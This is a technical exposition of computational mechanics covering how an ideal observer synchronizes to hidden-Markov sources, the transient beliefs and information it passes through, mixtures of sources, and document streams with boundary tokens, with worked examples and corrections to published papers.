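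In the Even Process, the single symbol 0 is a synchronizing word because it always leaves the process in state A. Until the first 0, the observer doesn't know whether the current block has had an even or an odd number of 1s.

| Tokens read | Probability of being unsynchronized | Belief over (A, B) if unsynchronized | Average uncertainty about the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (2/3, 1/3) | 0.918 bits |
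| 1 | 2/3 | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.667 bits |
| 2 | 1/2 | (2/3, 1/3) | 0.459 bits |
| 3 | 1/3 | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.333 bits |
| 4 | 1/4 | (2/3, 1/3) | 0.230 bits |

The next token is a 1 with probability 2/3 from the belief (2/3, 1/3) and with probability 3/4 from (1/2, 1/2). Their product is 1/2, so the probability of being unsynchronized halves every two tokens. Crutchfield and colleagues give an average synchronization time of 10/3 tokens, which equals the sum of the probabilities in the second column if the table continues forever.

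For the Even Process, no fixed number of tokens is always enough to synchronize, since a document could open with a thousand 1s. *The Many Roads to Synchrony* (James, Mahoney and colleagues, 2010) expresses this through the Markov order, the smallest number of recent tokens that predict as well as the entire past. The paper shows that this order equals the length of the longest synchronizing word that doesn't begin with a shorter one. The order is three for Z1R and infinite for the Even Process, where any number of 1s followed by a 0 is such a word. It depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities.

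Observers can synchronize exactly to some processes with infinite Markov order. With the Even Process, for example, they do so after a finite number of tokens with probability 1, although no fixed number is always enough. In a survey of ε-machines, James and colleagues found that infinite order predominates, and they conclude that "most, if not all, observers cannot synchronize exactly". That conclusion doesn't follow from infinite order alone.

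If every document starts in A and the observer knows it, the observer is certain of the state at every position. Crutchfield and colleagues make no assumptions about a process's internal starting conditions because knowing them "obviates the very question of synchronization". But the observer stays certain only if the current state and token determine the next state. In Mess3 they don't, so an observer who knows that the document starts in state 1 becomes unsure at the first token. If that token is B, the belief becomes (0.593, 0.374, 0.033).

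### Certainty only in the limit

Travers and Crutchfield's *Asymptotic Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (2010) deals with ε-machines that have no synchronizing word, such as the one for the Alternating Biased Coins process. Suppose two coins are tossed alternately, one landing heads with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4, and the observer doesn't know which was tossed first. Either order can produce any sequence of heads and tails, so the observer can't determine the order with certainty from any finite sequence.

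Each toss multiplies the odds in favour of the true order by 3 with probability 3/4, and divides them by 3 with probability 1/4. In a typical sequence of L tosses, the odds therefore grow as 3^(L/2), reaching around 59,000 to 1 after 20 tosses. The probability the observer gives the wrong order is multiplied by about 0.58 with each toss. The average uncertainty over all sequences falls more slowly, by a factor of about 0.87 per toss, because rare misleading sequences make up most of it. Similarly, a loss curve averaged over documents may fall more slowly than the loss on a typical document.

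Travers and Crutchfield prove that every finite ε-machine synchronizes at least in this limiting sense, and that the average uncertainty about the state falls exponentially. They also connect it to prediction. Let U(L) be the average uncertainty about the state after L tokens. Then

h(L+1) − h ≤ U(L)

so the extra loss at a position can't exceed the uncertainty about the state just before it. In the Even Process, for example, the extra loss at the second token is 0.208 bits, and the uncertainty about the state is 0.667 bits. This form of the inequality assumes a stationary start. For other starts, we have to replace h with the average loss at that position of an observer who knows the state.

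Berlinkov (2014), in *On the Synchronization Rate for e-machines*, shows how to approximate the rates for both kinds of machine in time polynomial in the number of states. He notes that the rate for exact machines doesn't depend on the initial distribution. This rate measures how soon the source emits a word that would synchronize an observer who considers every state possible. An observer who already knows the starting state doesn't need such a word, although the source takes just as long to emit one.

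### Adding up the uncertainty

Researchers use two totals to measure how much uncertainty an observer goes through on the way to synchronization. The synchronization information is the sum of the uncertainties about the state:

SI = U(0) + U(1) + U(2) + …

The transient information uses only the uncertainty about tokens:

TI = 1·[h(1) − h] + 2·[h(2) − h] + 3·[h(3) − h] + …

(In the literature, these are **S** and **T**, but the notation here avoids confusion with states and transition matrices.) The excess entropy E is the same sum as TI without the factors 1, 2, 3 and so on. After L tokens, an ideal predictor has yet to incur part of E as extra loss. Adding up the amounts left after 0, 1, 2 and more tokens gives TI, so extra loss counts more the later it comes.

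SI and TI are both 3.17 bits for the Even Process and both 2.84 bits for Z1R. In the Golden Mean Process the first token shows the state, so SI equals the initial uncertainty of 0.918 bits, while TI is 0.252 bits. Crutchfield and colleagues prove that SI is never less than TI for a stationary process. The difference measures information about earlier states that an observer couldn't recover even from the infinite future.

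The inequality can fail for documents. If the Even Process starts in state A and the observer knows this, SI is zero. But the uncertainty about the next token still differs from 2/3 of a bit at each position, and the formula for TI gives 0.148 bits. This total comes from the nonstationary start, since the observer has nothing to learn about the state.

In Mess3 the uncertainty about the hidden state never falls below 0.08 bits, so SI is infinite. *Exact Complexity* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Riechers, 2013) notes that SI is infinite whenever an observer can't synchronize to the states of the chosen machine. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (Riechers and Crutchfield, 2017) subtracts the limiting uncertainty from each term before summing, which leaves only the uncertainty that goes away as the observer reads.

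### How probability leaves the transient beliefs

If we list the transient beliefs first, the matrix W of moves between beliefs has the form

| | To transient | To recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| From transient | B | C |
| From recurrent | 0 | R |

The probability of still holding a transient belief after L tokens is the sum of the entries in the starting belief's row of B^L. In the long run it shrinks per token by a factor equal to the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of B. (An eigenvalue is a number by which a matrix multiplies some particular vector without changing its direction.)

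The Even Process has two transient beliefs, which lead to each other with probabilities 2/3 and 3/4, so the eigenvalues of B are ±√(1/2), or about ±0.707. The probability of still being in a transient belief halves every two tokens. In Z1R the transient beliefs lead only forwards, from the start to "Seen 1" and then to "Seen 10". All eigenvalues of B are zero and B³ = 0, so no probability remains in the transient beliefs after three tokens. Riechers and Crutchfield explain that zero eigenvalues like these typically come from tree-like structures among the beliefs and affect only a finite number of positions.

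When the number of beliefs is finite and W has enough independent eigenvectors, the uncertainty about the next token from a stationary start is the entropy rate plus a sum of decaying terms:

h(ℓ) = h + c₁λ₁^(ℓ−1) + c₂λ₂^(ℓ−1) + …

Each λ is an eigenvalue smaller than 1 in absolute value, and each c is a constant that depends on the source and the initial belief. Summing over positions gives E as the sum of the terms c/(1 − λ), and TI as the sum of c/(1 − λ)². An eigenvalue near 1 can therefore add much more to TI than to E, though Riechers and Crutchfield warn that its contribution also depends on c. In the Even Process, c is 0.273 for the positive eigenvalue and −0.021 for the negative one, so the positive eigenvalue accounts for almost all of E and TI.

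The eigenvalues of R explain how sources behave when they start in a known state. For the Even Process they are 1 and −1/2, so the irregularity after a start in A changes sign and halves with each token. For Z1R they are the three cube roots of 1, which all have absolute value 1, so the cycle 0, 0, 1 never fades. According to Riechers and Crutchfield, such periodic terms should have no weight when the start is stationary.

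The average loss over documents can therefore change with position because the observer is learning the state, or because the source is approaching its long-run behavior after a special start. Both can happen in the same set of documents, and the shape of the loss curve may not be enough to tell them apart.

### When a wrong initial belief disappears

Suppose two readers use the correct matrices but start from different beliefs, only one of which is right. In the Even Process, their beliefs become identical after the first 0. In general, a synchronizing word of an ε-machine brings any two initial beliefs to the same state of knowledge, provided both give the observed tokens nonzero probability.

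In Mess3, readers' beliefs can also converge without any reader becoming certain of the state. Suppose one reader starts from the uniform belief and another starts certain of state 2. If the first three tokens are all A, the probabilities they assign to state 1 change as follows.

| Tokens seen | Weight on state 1, uniform start | Weight on state 1, certain of state 2 at the start |
|---|---|---|
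| A | 0.850 | 0.374 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.868 |
| AAA | 0.988 | 0.977 |

The two readers' beliefs converge whatever tokens they see, not only on a run of As. Every entry in the three token matrices of Mess3 is positive, and a theorem by Garrett Birkhoff guarantees that updates with such matrices bring beliefs closer together. The distance between two beliefs here is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the odds they give to any pair of states. Once both beliefs give every state some weight, each further token reduces this distance to at most 17/19 of its previous value. The influence of the initial belief therefore shrinks exponentially, although neither reader ever learns the hidden state.

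In other sources, a wrong belief can last forever. Suppose a reader of the Alternating Biased Coins process is certain that the 3/4 coin went first, but the 1/4 coin did. Heads and tails are both possible under either order, so no toss can contradict this belief, and Bayes's rule can't raise a probability of zero. The reader's loss is then 0.79 bits per token higher on average for the rest of the document. In Z1R, by contrast, a reader who is certain of the wrong state soon sees a token that the belief rules out, and the update divides zero by zero.

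The outcome is very different if the reader initially gives the true order even a small weight, say one in a thousand. The bound on the extra loss from a wrong initial belief then limits the total to log2(1000), or about 10 bits. In a typical sequence, the reader gives the true order more weight than the false one after about a dozen tosses.

The bound holds for any finite HMM. Because it keeps the total extra loss finite however long the document is, the average extra loss per token must approach zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger and more general result in 1962. If an observer gives positive probability to every event that really has positive probability, then with probability 1 the observer's forecasts of the entire future converge to the correct ones. Their theorem doesn't require stationarity, so it covers a source that always starts in a special way.

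It concerns forecasts, though, and two readers can make the same forecasts but hold different beliefs about the hidden states. Travers and Crutchfield give the example of the Noisy Period-2 Process, which alternates between a 1 and the toss of a biased coin. Their HMM for it has four states in a ring, where two would be enough. States 1 and 3 are duplicates, as are 2 and 4. A reader can work out whether a coin toss comes next, but the initial odds between a state and its duplicate move round the ring and never change. This doesn't affect predictions, because duplicates give the same probabilities for future symbols. The example also shows that a wrong belief can persist even when every state can reach every other.

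Beliefs about hidden states must converge if, in addition, no two beliefs give the same distribution over futures. In a finite HMM, the probabilities of words up to some fixed length then determine the belief through linear equations. If two readers' forecasts for those words become nearly equal, their beliefs must also become nearly equal. In filtering theory, the study of how to track a hidden signal through noisy observations, this condition is called observability. Ramon van Handel proved in 2009 that it implies forgetting for a broad class of models in continuous time. With Pavel Chigansky, he later used results on forgetting to determine when the long-run distribution of beliefs is unique.

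### Infinitely many states

Travers and Crutchfield prove their results only for finite ε-machines and leave machines with countably many states to future work. Their proof for exact machines takes the smallest of finitely many positive probabilities. With infinitely many states, the probabilities can come arbitrarily close to zero, in which case they have no positive lower bound.

An observer can synchronize with probability 1 and still need infinite time on average. This happens with a source that emits 0s separated by runs of 1s, where the distance from one 0 to the next is at least k tokens with probability 1/k². The causal state is the number of tokens since the latest 0, so there are infinitely many causal states, but a single 0 synchronizes the observer. From a stationary start, the probability of seeing no 0 in the first L tokens is about 0.61/L. After 100 tokens this is 0.6%, compared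 with less than one in a thousand trillion for the Even Process. The source's statistical complexity is finite, but its synchronization information is infinite.

Mess3 has uncountably many causal states, so an observer can't measure progress by adding up the uncertainty over a list of states. The distance between beliefs still works as a measure, and it shrinks exponentially. Having infinitely many causal states therefore doesn't by itself slow an observer's recovery from a wrong initial belief. Recovery can still be slow with only a few states when a document comes from one of many similar sources, because the observer must also identify the source.

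## Documents drawn from many sources

A document usually keeps the same language, genre and author throughout. A new reader has to work these out, as well as the text's current state. Ray and colleagues give the example of a text that opens with "Do not make". A forum post and an instruction manual could both begin this way, but they would continue differently.

In the simplest model, a single source, chosen at random before the first token, generates the whole document. The process is nonergodic because even an infinitely long document reflects the statistics of only one source.

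### A weight on each source and a belief within it

Suppose there are two sources, A and B, each with its own HMM. Ray and colleagues combine them into one HMM that has all the hidden states of both. For each token x, its matrix T(x) is

| | To states of A | To states of B |
|---|---|---|
| From states of A | TA(x) | 0 |
| From states of B | 0 | TB(x) |

The zeros keep the generator inside the source it started in. With more sources there are more blocks on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If a document comes from A with probability a and from B with probability b, and the two sources have initial beliefs ηA and ηB, the combined initial belief is

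η0 = (a ηA, b ηB)

This doesn't require stationarity, so each source can have its own characteristic opening.

Let qA(x) = ηA TA(x) **1** be the probability that an observer who knew the source was A would give to token x, and define qB(x) in the same way. When x arrives, the ordinary belief update turns ηA into ηA TA(x) / qA(x), as if A were the only source. The odds between the sources become

a′ / b′ = (a / b) × qA(x) / qB(x)

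The belief therefore always splits into a weight on each source and a belief within each source. The sources affect each other only through the weights, which shift towards the sources that gave the latest token a higher probability.

For example, suppose a document is equally likely to come from Z1R, started at an unknown phase, or from a fair coin. A first token of 1 has probability 1/2 under both, so the weights on the two sources stay equal, but the belief over Z1R's states becomes (1/3, 0, 2/3). A second 1 has probability 1/3 under Z1R and 1/2 under the coin, which lowers the weight on Z1R to 0.4. The observer now knows that Z1R is in S0 if it is the source, although the source is probably the coin. A third 1 would rule out Z1R, but no sequence can rule out the coin.

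### Two coins

Suppose the sources are two coins, one with heads probability 1/4 and the other 3/4, and both are equally likely to produce the document. A coin has only one hidden state, so the belief consists only of the weights on the two coins. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 3/4 coin by 3 and each tail divides them by 3.

Before the first toss, heads has probability 1/2, so h(1) is 1 bit. After a head, the weight on the 3/4 coin is 3/4, and the probability of another head is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625. By symmetry, a tail is followed by another tail with the same probability, so h(2) is the uncertainty of a 0.625 coin, or 0.954 bits. If the first two tosses agree, which happens with probability 5/8, the next toss matches them with probability 0.7, and its uncertainty is 0.881 bits. If they differ, heads has probability 1/2 again and the uncertainty is 1 bit. The average,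 h(3), is 0.926 bits.

| Tosses seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next toss (bits) | 1 | 0.954 | 0.926 | 0.904 | 0.887 |
| Uncertainty about the coin (bits) | 1 | 0.811 | 0.668 | 0.554 | 0.461 |

The upper row falls towards 0.811 bits, the uncertainty of a toss when the coin is known. At each position, the excess over this limit equals the amount by which the next toss reduces the uncertainty about the coin. For instance, the first toss is 0.189 bits more uncertain than it would be to someone who knew the coin, and seeing it lowers the uncertainty about the coin by 0.189 bits. Over an endless document, the excess adds up to exactly 1 bit, the initial uncertainty about the coin.

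No finite sequence settles which coin it is, because either coin can produce any sequence, so the weights get close to 0 and 1 but never reach them. Every belief a reader of a finite document can hold is therefore transient, including the starting belief, although a reader with even odds has a 50% chance of returning to them later. A reader would need an infinite past to reach either of the two causal states, one for each coin.

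### New transient states

In *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, Crutchfield builds the machine for each of several mixtures like this one. The recurrent parts are copies of the machines for the separate sources. The mixture adds only transient states, but there can be infinitely many of them, even when the sources are very simple.

One of his examples mixes a source that emits only 1s with a source that alternates between 0 and 1, and has just two transient states, the start and the belief after a first 1. Another example mixes the Golden Mean Process with its mirror image, which never emits two 0s in a row. This mixture has five transient states, and the reader can move among them as long as 0s and 1s alternate. The latest token is enough to predict either source alone, but no fixed number of recent tokens is enough to predict the mixture.

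A source of 1s and a fair coin give infinitely many transient states. A single 0 identifies the coin. After k tokens that are all 1s, the coin still has weight 1/(2^k + 1), which is different for every k and never zero. The coins with heads probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 also give infinitely many transient states, one for each possible difference between the numbers of heads and tails.

Another of his examples mixes ten sources that have 17 recurrent states in total. He says the mixture has uncountably many transient states, but as with Jurgens and Crutchfield's mixed states, this is true only if the count includes limits that no finite word reaches.

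Crutchfield measures the effect of mixing with the transient information TI, which counts extra loss more heavily the later it comes. TI is about 5.95 bit-symbols (bits summed over positions) for the mixture of the two coins. The average of the coins' separate values is 0, since there is nothing to learn about a coin whose bias is known.

The paper's numbers are correct, but some of its algebra is wrong. It states that the entropy of a block of tokens from a mixture is at most the average of the sources' block entropies, when it is actually at least that average. For a single toss, the mixture of two coins has an entropy of 1 bit, while the average of the coins' entropies is 0.811 bits. The paper's next bound, that the mixture's block entropy is at most this average plus the entropy of the choice of source, is correct.

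From this bound the paper derives that TI for a mixture is at most the average TI of its sources. But the derivation subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't give an upper bound. Crutchfield's own calculations contradict the result, and he concludes that it fails to account for the transient states. An exact formula is available if the sources are stationary, ergodic and distinct, and the choice between them has finite entropy:

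TI of the mixture = average TI of the sources + V(0) + V(1) + V(2) + …

where V(n) is the average uncertainty about the source after n tokens. To see why, recall that TI adds up the extra loss still to come after 0, 1, 2 and more tokens. Part of that loss would remain for a reader who knew the source. The rest comes from not knowing it, and equals the uncertainty about the source that the reader has yet to resolve.

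| Two equally likely sources | Transient states | Average TI of the sources | Summed uncertainty about the source | TI of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1s; alternating 0 and 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.69 | 2.19 |
| Golden Mean; its mirror image | 5 | 0.25 | 4.17 | 4.42 |
| All 1s; fair coin | infinitely many | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Coins with heads probability 1/4 and 3/4 | infinitely many | 0 | 5.98 | 5.98 |

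Crutchfield's estimates for the last three rows are slightly lower, at 4.29, 2.78 and 5.95, because he calculates them from blocks of limited length.

Two of the beliefs in the paper also disagree with Bayes's rule. In the first mixture in the table, the source of 1s always emits a 1 first, and the alternating source does so half the time. After a 1, their weights should be 2/3 and 1/3, but the paper gives 1/2 each. The same reasoning gives 2/3 and 1/3 for the source of 1s and the fair coin, where the paper has 3/4 and 1/4. These slips do not affect the values of TI.

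The number of transient states is a poor guide to how much a reader loses. The second mixture has five and the third has infinitely many, but the second has the larger TI. In all four cases, not knowing the source adds 1 bit to an ideal predictor's total loss. By the general bound on the extra loss from an initial belief, a million equally likely authors would add at most 20 bits, whatever the document's length.

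### A bag with every possible coin

The total cost can be infinite when sources differ by a continuous quantity. Suppose a bag contains coins with every heads probability between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and each document records the tosses of one coin. Riechers and colleagues show that after ℓ tosses the excess loss per toss is about 1/(2ℓ) nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and equals 1.443 bits.)

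The derivation begins with a rule that Laplace found in the eighteenth century. After k heads in ℓ tosses, the probability that the next toss is a head is (k + 1)/(ℓ + 2). When all biases are equally likely, every number of heads from 0 to ℓ is also equally likely. The average uncertainty about the next toss is therefore

h(ℓ+1) = [ B(1/(ℓ+2)) + B(2/(ℓ+2)) + … + B((ℓ+1)/(ℓ+2)) ] / (ℓ+1)

where B(p) is the uncertainty, in nats, about a toss with heads probability p. The ℓ + 1 points in the sum divide the interval from 0 to 1 into ℓ + 2 equal parts. The sum is therefore close to ℓ + 2 times the area under the curve B, which is exactly 1/2. This gives

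h(ℓ+1) ≈ (1/2) × (ℓ+2)/(ℓ+1) = 1/2 + 1/(2(ℓ+1))

A reader who knew each document's coin would have an average loss of 1/2 nat per toss. The excess is therefore about 1/(2(ℓ+1)), or nearly 1/(2ℓ) when ℓ is large.

| Tosses seen | Exact excess (nats) | 1/(2ℓ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0385 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.00483 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.000498 | 0.0005 |

The excess roughly halves each time the number of tosses the reader has seen doubles, but with the two coins it falls exponentially. This difference affects the total excess, because terms of the form 1/(2ℓ) add up to about half the natural logarithm of the document's length, which has no upper limit.

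The factor of 1/2 also appears for sources other than coins. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby) showed that if a source has a finite number of unknown parameters, the information that its past gives about its future grows logarithmically, with a coefficient proportional to the number of parameters. *Signatures of Infinity* (Crutchfield and Marzen, 2015) gives a shorter derivation. After ℓ tokens, the reader's uncertainty about each parameter typically has a width proportional to 1/√ℓ. Narrowing an estimate by that factor takes (1/2) log ℓ of information. With K parameters the total is (K/2) log ℓ, and its slope, K/(2ℓ), is the excess loss per token in nats.

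A large but finite bag behaves much the same way for a long time. Riechers and colleagues analyse N coins with evenly spaced biases and find that the excess eventually falls exponentially when N is small, but approaches the 1/(2ℓ) law as N grows. Suppose 99 coins have heads probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. After 2,500 tosses of the fair coin, the observed fraction of heads still has a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the gap between neighbouring coins' probabilities. A document of a few hundred tosses would therefore give a reader little sign that the number of coins was finite.

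### Why loss on one coin can rise at first

The averages above are over all the coins in the bag. On a single coin, the loss can go up as the reader sees more tosses, as Riechers and colleagues point out for a fair coin drawn from a bag of coins with many different biases.

Before any tosses, the reader forecasts heads with probability 1/2, which is correct for a fair coin, and the expected loss is 0.693 nats. After one toss, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 2/3 if the toss was heads and 1/3 if it was tails. Both forecasts are wrong, and the expected loss rises to 0.752 nats. It reaches 0.765 after two tosses, drops to 0.764 after three, and then keeps falling toward 0.693.

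The reader is right to update on the first toss, because most coins in the bag are biased and a head is therefore evidence of a bias towards heads. For a coin with heads probability 0.9, the expected loss falls from 0.693 to 0.530 nats after one toss. Averaged over the bag, such decreases outweigh the increases on coins that are nearly fair.

The theorem that average uncertainty never rises in a stationary process still holds, because it concerns the average over all documents. But a model's loss on one kind of document may rise over the first few tokens, even if the model is an ideal predictor of the whole collection. How far it rises depends on what else is in the collection.

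### Other causes of the same curve

Riechers and colleagues warn that a loss curve falling as a power of position does not prove that the documents come from many sources, because a single ergodic source can also produce one if its tokens have nested structure, as in a context-free grammar. Such a grammar builds a sentence by repeatedly expanding phrases into smaller phrases, so brackets can contain further brackets.

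Riechers and colleagues cite Henry Lin and Max Tegmark, who explain power-law correlations using the tree of expansions that produced the text. Two tokens a distance d apart in the text are typically only about log d steps apart in the tree, so correlations that shrink by a constant factor with each step in the tree shrink as a power of d in the text. Natural language has nested phrases as well as many authors and subjects, so Riechers and colleagues conclude that power laws in language have at least two separate origins.

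Crutchfield and Marzen note that the shared information between past and future also grows logarithmically in an ergodic process at the onset of chaos, where a system's period has doubled infinitely many times. They agree with Bialek and colleagues that the rate of growth is a useful measure of complexity, but argue that one also has to know which mechanism causes the growth.

Curves that aren't power laws are equally ambiguous. If we swap heads and tails on every second toss of the Alternating Biased Coins process, we get the mixture of coins with heads probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. This relabelling doesn't change any entropies, so both processes have h(ℓ) = 1, 0.954, 0.926 and so on, even though the alternating process is ergodic and the mixture is not.

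For real text, the curve may not follow the 1/(2ℓ) law. Crutchfield and Marzen mention empirical evidence for Hilberg's law, under which the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of N tokens grows as √N. The excess loss would then fall roughly as 1/√ℓ, and doubling the context would reduce it by only about 30%. A mixture of finite HMMs that differ in a finite number of parameters can't follow Hilberg's law indefinitely, because its shared information grows only logarithmically. Bialek and colleagues associate power-law growth in shared information with models that have infinitely many parameters, and see hints that language belongs in that class.

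### Documents that end too soon

How long it takes to identify a source depends on how the possible sources differ. Riechers and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the sources use different tokens, one token can be enough. In their example, two sources share filler words, but one follows "Mr." with "Dursley" and the other with "Wonka", so the first surname identifies the source. If the sources use the same tokens but differ in which sequences they can produce, the reader has to wait for a sequence that one of them can't produce. If they differ only in probabilities, like coins with different biases, the reader can approach certainty but never reach it.

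These differences form a hierarchy in real text. Riechers and colleagues describe a reader who first works out the language, then the genre, the author and the author's attitude. The uncertainties at each level add up to the total uncertainty about the source, but the reader may identify the language within a few words and still be unsure of the author's attitude when the text ends.

For the coins with heads probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, this is what happens in short documents:

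| Length of document (tosses) | Average uncertainty about the coin at the end (bits) | Documents in which the true coin has less than 99% weight at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.386 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.163 | 47% |
| 20 | 0.032 | 10% |

These two coins are so different that a reader typically needs only about eight tosses to reach odds of 99 to 1. If their heads probabilities were 0.50 and 0.55, it would typically take about 900. After 300 tosses the odds would typically be only 4.5 to 1, so many documents of that length would end with the reader still in serious doubt about the source. This doubt would add little to the loss, however. Not knowing which of two equally likely coins is being tossed adds at most 1 bit to the total expected loss, and when sources take a long time to tell apart, the forecasts for them are also similar.

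Identification can also come too late when the sources have no randomness of their own. *Infinite Excess Entropy Processes with Countable-State Generators* (2011) describes a mixture of periodic sources in which source i, for each i ≥ 2, repeats i − 1 ones followed by a 0. Once readers have seen two 0s, they know the period and can predict everything that follows. But long periods are so common in this mixture that the initial uncertainty about the source is infinite. Under the paper's weights, about 7% of documents have a period of more than 1,000 tokens, and about 3% have one of more than a million. If a 1,000-token document has a period of more than 1,000, it contains at most one 0, and its reader never learns the period.

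The transient phase can therefore fill a whole document, in which case the reader makes every prediction from transient states and never reaches the recurrent ones. Grassberger complained in 2017 that recent papers on computational mechanics no longer discussed transient states, which he considered crucial for prediction in the early phases of observation. He also noted that at the onset of chaos, every finite part of the machine is transient. Crutchfield's 2025 paper makes transient states central to the theory of mixtures, so the two now largely agree that these states are important.

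The end of a document also limits the value of identifying its source, because that knowledge helps predict only the remaining tokens. For sources with K continuous parameters, Crutchfield and Marzen find that the first M tokens and the next N share about (K/2) log(MN/(M+N)) of information, ignoring slower-growing terms. In a document of fixed length, this shared information is greatest at the midpoint, because the reader has learned little about the source near the beginning and has little left to predict near the end.

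Bialek and colleagues simulated a source that changes at regular intervals. They generated a chain of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, and drew a new random strength for the interaction between neighbours every 400,000 spins. The entropy of short blocks contained the logarithmic term expected of a mixture with an unknown parameter. The term was absent from a chain in which the strength never changed. Crutchfield and Marzen explain that the changing chain resembles many samples from a mixture laid end to end, and that the logarithmic growth must stop by the time the blocks are 400,000 spins long.

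## Restarts with a marked boundary

In the simulation by Bialek and colleagues, nothing in the data marked when the chain of spins changed its interaction strength. Suppose instead that a token # marks every change, appearing at each boundary between documents and nowhere else. Suppose also that the documents are independent draws from one distribution and have a finite average length. Then the document stream is an ordinary source of the kind computational mechanics was built for, and the restarts are part of its regular behavior.

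The argument for this uses standard results on Markov chains and information theory, not a theorem from the computational mechanics literature. The closest published result comes from coding theory. *Word-Valued Sources* (Timo, Blackmore and Hanlen, 2009) studies streams made by placing words from a fixed list end to end, and proves that the stream is ergodic whenever the sequence of words is. That list is finite, so word length has a maximum, which the derivation below doesn't need.

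### The matrix for the boundary token

Suppose an HMM generates single documents, and let e be the column of stopping probabilities, where e(i) is the probability that a document in hidden state i ends instead of emitting another token. The probabilities of all the ordinary tokens from state i therefore add up to 1 − e(i).

When a document ends, the stream emits # and the next document starts in a state drawn from η0. The probability of emitting # from state i and landing in state j is therefore e(i) times η0(j). In matrix form,

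T(#) = e η0

This is a column times a row, so every row of T(#) is a multiple of η0. Such a matrix has rank one. If a reader with belief η sees a #, the usual update gives

η T(#) / (η T(#) **1**) = (η e) η0 / (η e) = η0

The number η e is the probability the reader gave to the document ending here. The product depends on the old belief only through this number, which cancels in the division. The belief after # is therefore η0, whatever came before.

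Because documents are assumed to be independent, every row of T(#) uses the same distribution over starting states, η0. If the subject of one document affected the next, each row would have its own distribution, and the rank of T(#) would generally be higher than one.

Suppose, for example, that each document records the tosses of one coin, with heads probability 1/4 or 3/4. Before each toss, the document ends with probability 1/4. The stream has two hidden states, one for each coin.

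| Current coin | Heads | Tails | # |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads probability 1/4 | 3/16, same coin | 9/16, same coin | 1/8 to each coin |
| Heads probability 3/4 | 9/16, same coin | 3/16, same coin | 1/8 to each coin |

The matrices for heads and tails are diagonal, like those of any mixture of coins. Only # can move the stream from one coin to the other. After three heads, the reader gives the 3/4 coin a weight of 27/28. If # comes next, the weight goes back to 1/2.

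In this example both coins have the same stopping probability, so a document's length gives no information about which coin produced it. But if documents from one source tend to be short, each further token is evidence against that source. The update accounts for this because the matrices T(x) include the probability of continuing.

### What a reader knows after a boundary

A # determines the predictive state. Every reader who has just seen one assigns the same probabilities to all futures, and knowing the earlier tokens would not improve these predictions. The symbol # is therefore a synchronizing word of length one for the machine built from these predictive states.

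The boundary marker usually doesn't reveal the hidden state. In the stream of coin documents, the reader is typically less sure of the coin after a # than before it, because the earlier flips were evidence about the previous coin. The same token can therefore increase uncertainty about the hidden state while reducing uncertainty about the predictive state to zero. The marker reveals both states only when η0 puts all its weight on one hidden state, as with Z1R documents that always begin in S0.

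The same reset removes mistakes about the source. A reader who is wrongly certain of a coin can't correct this during the document. But if the reader uses the right matrix T(#), its belief returns to η0 at the next #, which is the correct belief for the start of a new document.

### Transient beliefs that return

Beliefs that are transient within a document recur in the stream. The starting belief returns at every #. Any other belief that a document can lead to also recurs, because each new document has the same positive probability of leading to it, independently of the others, so infinitely many documents in an endless stream lead to it.

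For Z1R documents with an unknown starting phase, we only have to add an arrow labelled # from each of the seven beliefs back to "Start". The machine still has seven beliefs, but all are now recurrent. If a document ends with probability 1/10 before each token, giving an average length of nine tokens, the reader spends 22% of the time in the four beliefs that were transient for a reader of one endless sequence.

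Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, analyse a source with this structure, the Simple Nonunifilar Source. It has two hidden states, A and B. From A it always emits a 0, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B it either emits a 0 and stays in B or emits a 1 and returns to A, again with equal probability. A 1 always leaves the source in A, so we can read each 1 as a # and each run of 0s as a document.

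After n 0s, the reader's weight on B is n/(n + 1). This weight is different for every n, so two hidden states produce infinitely many beliefs. The reader keeps returning to all of them because every 1 resets the count to zero.

### Infinite pasts again

Causal states are classes of infinite pasts. A single document has no infinite past, but the stationary version of the stream does, and with probability 1 that past contains a #. Tokens before the latest # don't help predict what comes next, so the prediction depends only on the current document so far.

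Two openings belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for how the document continues and where it ends, because what follows the next # has the same distribution in both cases. The causal states of the stream are therefore the predictive states of a single document, with # counted as its last token.

Coin documents with exactly three tosses have 15 possible openings, from the empty one to the eight complete documents. These openings form seven causal states: one before the first toss, two after the first, three after the second and one after the third. After the second toss only the number of heads matters, and after the third the next token is certain to be #.

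Mess3 has uncountably many causal states when it runs forever, but a stream of finite Mess3 documents has at most countably many, because a document has only countably many possible openings. Restarts can thus shrink the set of causal states. If document lengths have finite variance, the statistical complexity also becomes finite.

The result also settles part of the dispute over Grassberger's start node for marked streams. In these streams the start node is one of the causal states, because a reader who has just seen # is in the same position as one who has seen nothing. Defining the states by infinite pasts therefore gives the same machine as defining them by finite histories.

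A reader of the stream may also have to count how many tokens have passed since the current document began. If we replace every ordinary token with 0 and every # with 1, we get a renewal process, in which the gaps between 1s are independent draws from one distribution. Marzen and Crutchfield prove that the number of 0s since the latest 1 predicts such a process as well as its whole past does. They also show when a reader needs less than the full count. If a gap is equally likely to end at every step, the reader doesn't need to count. If that is true only beyond some length, the reader can stop counting at that length. If the probability of ending eventually follows a repeating pattern, the reader needs the full count until the pattern begins, and after that only the position within the pattern. In all other cases, the process has infinitely many causal states unless the gaps have a maximum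 length.

The count can take up most of the memory. The three-toss documents have a statistical complexity of 2.64 bits, of which 2 bits record the position within the document and 0.64 bits record what the tosses have shown about the coin.

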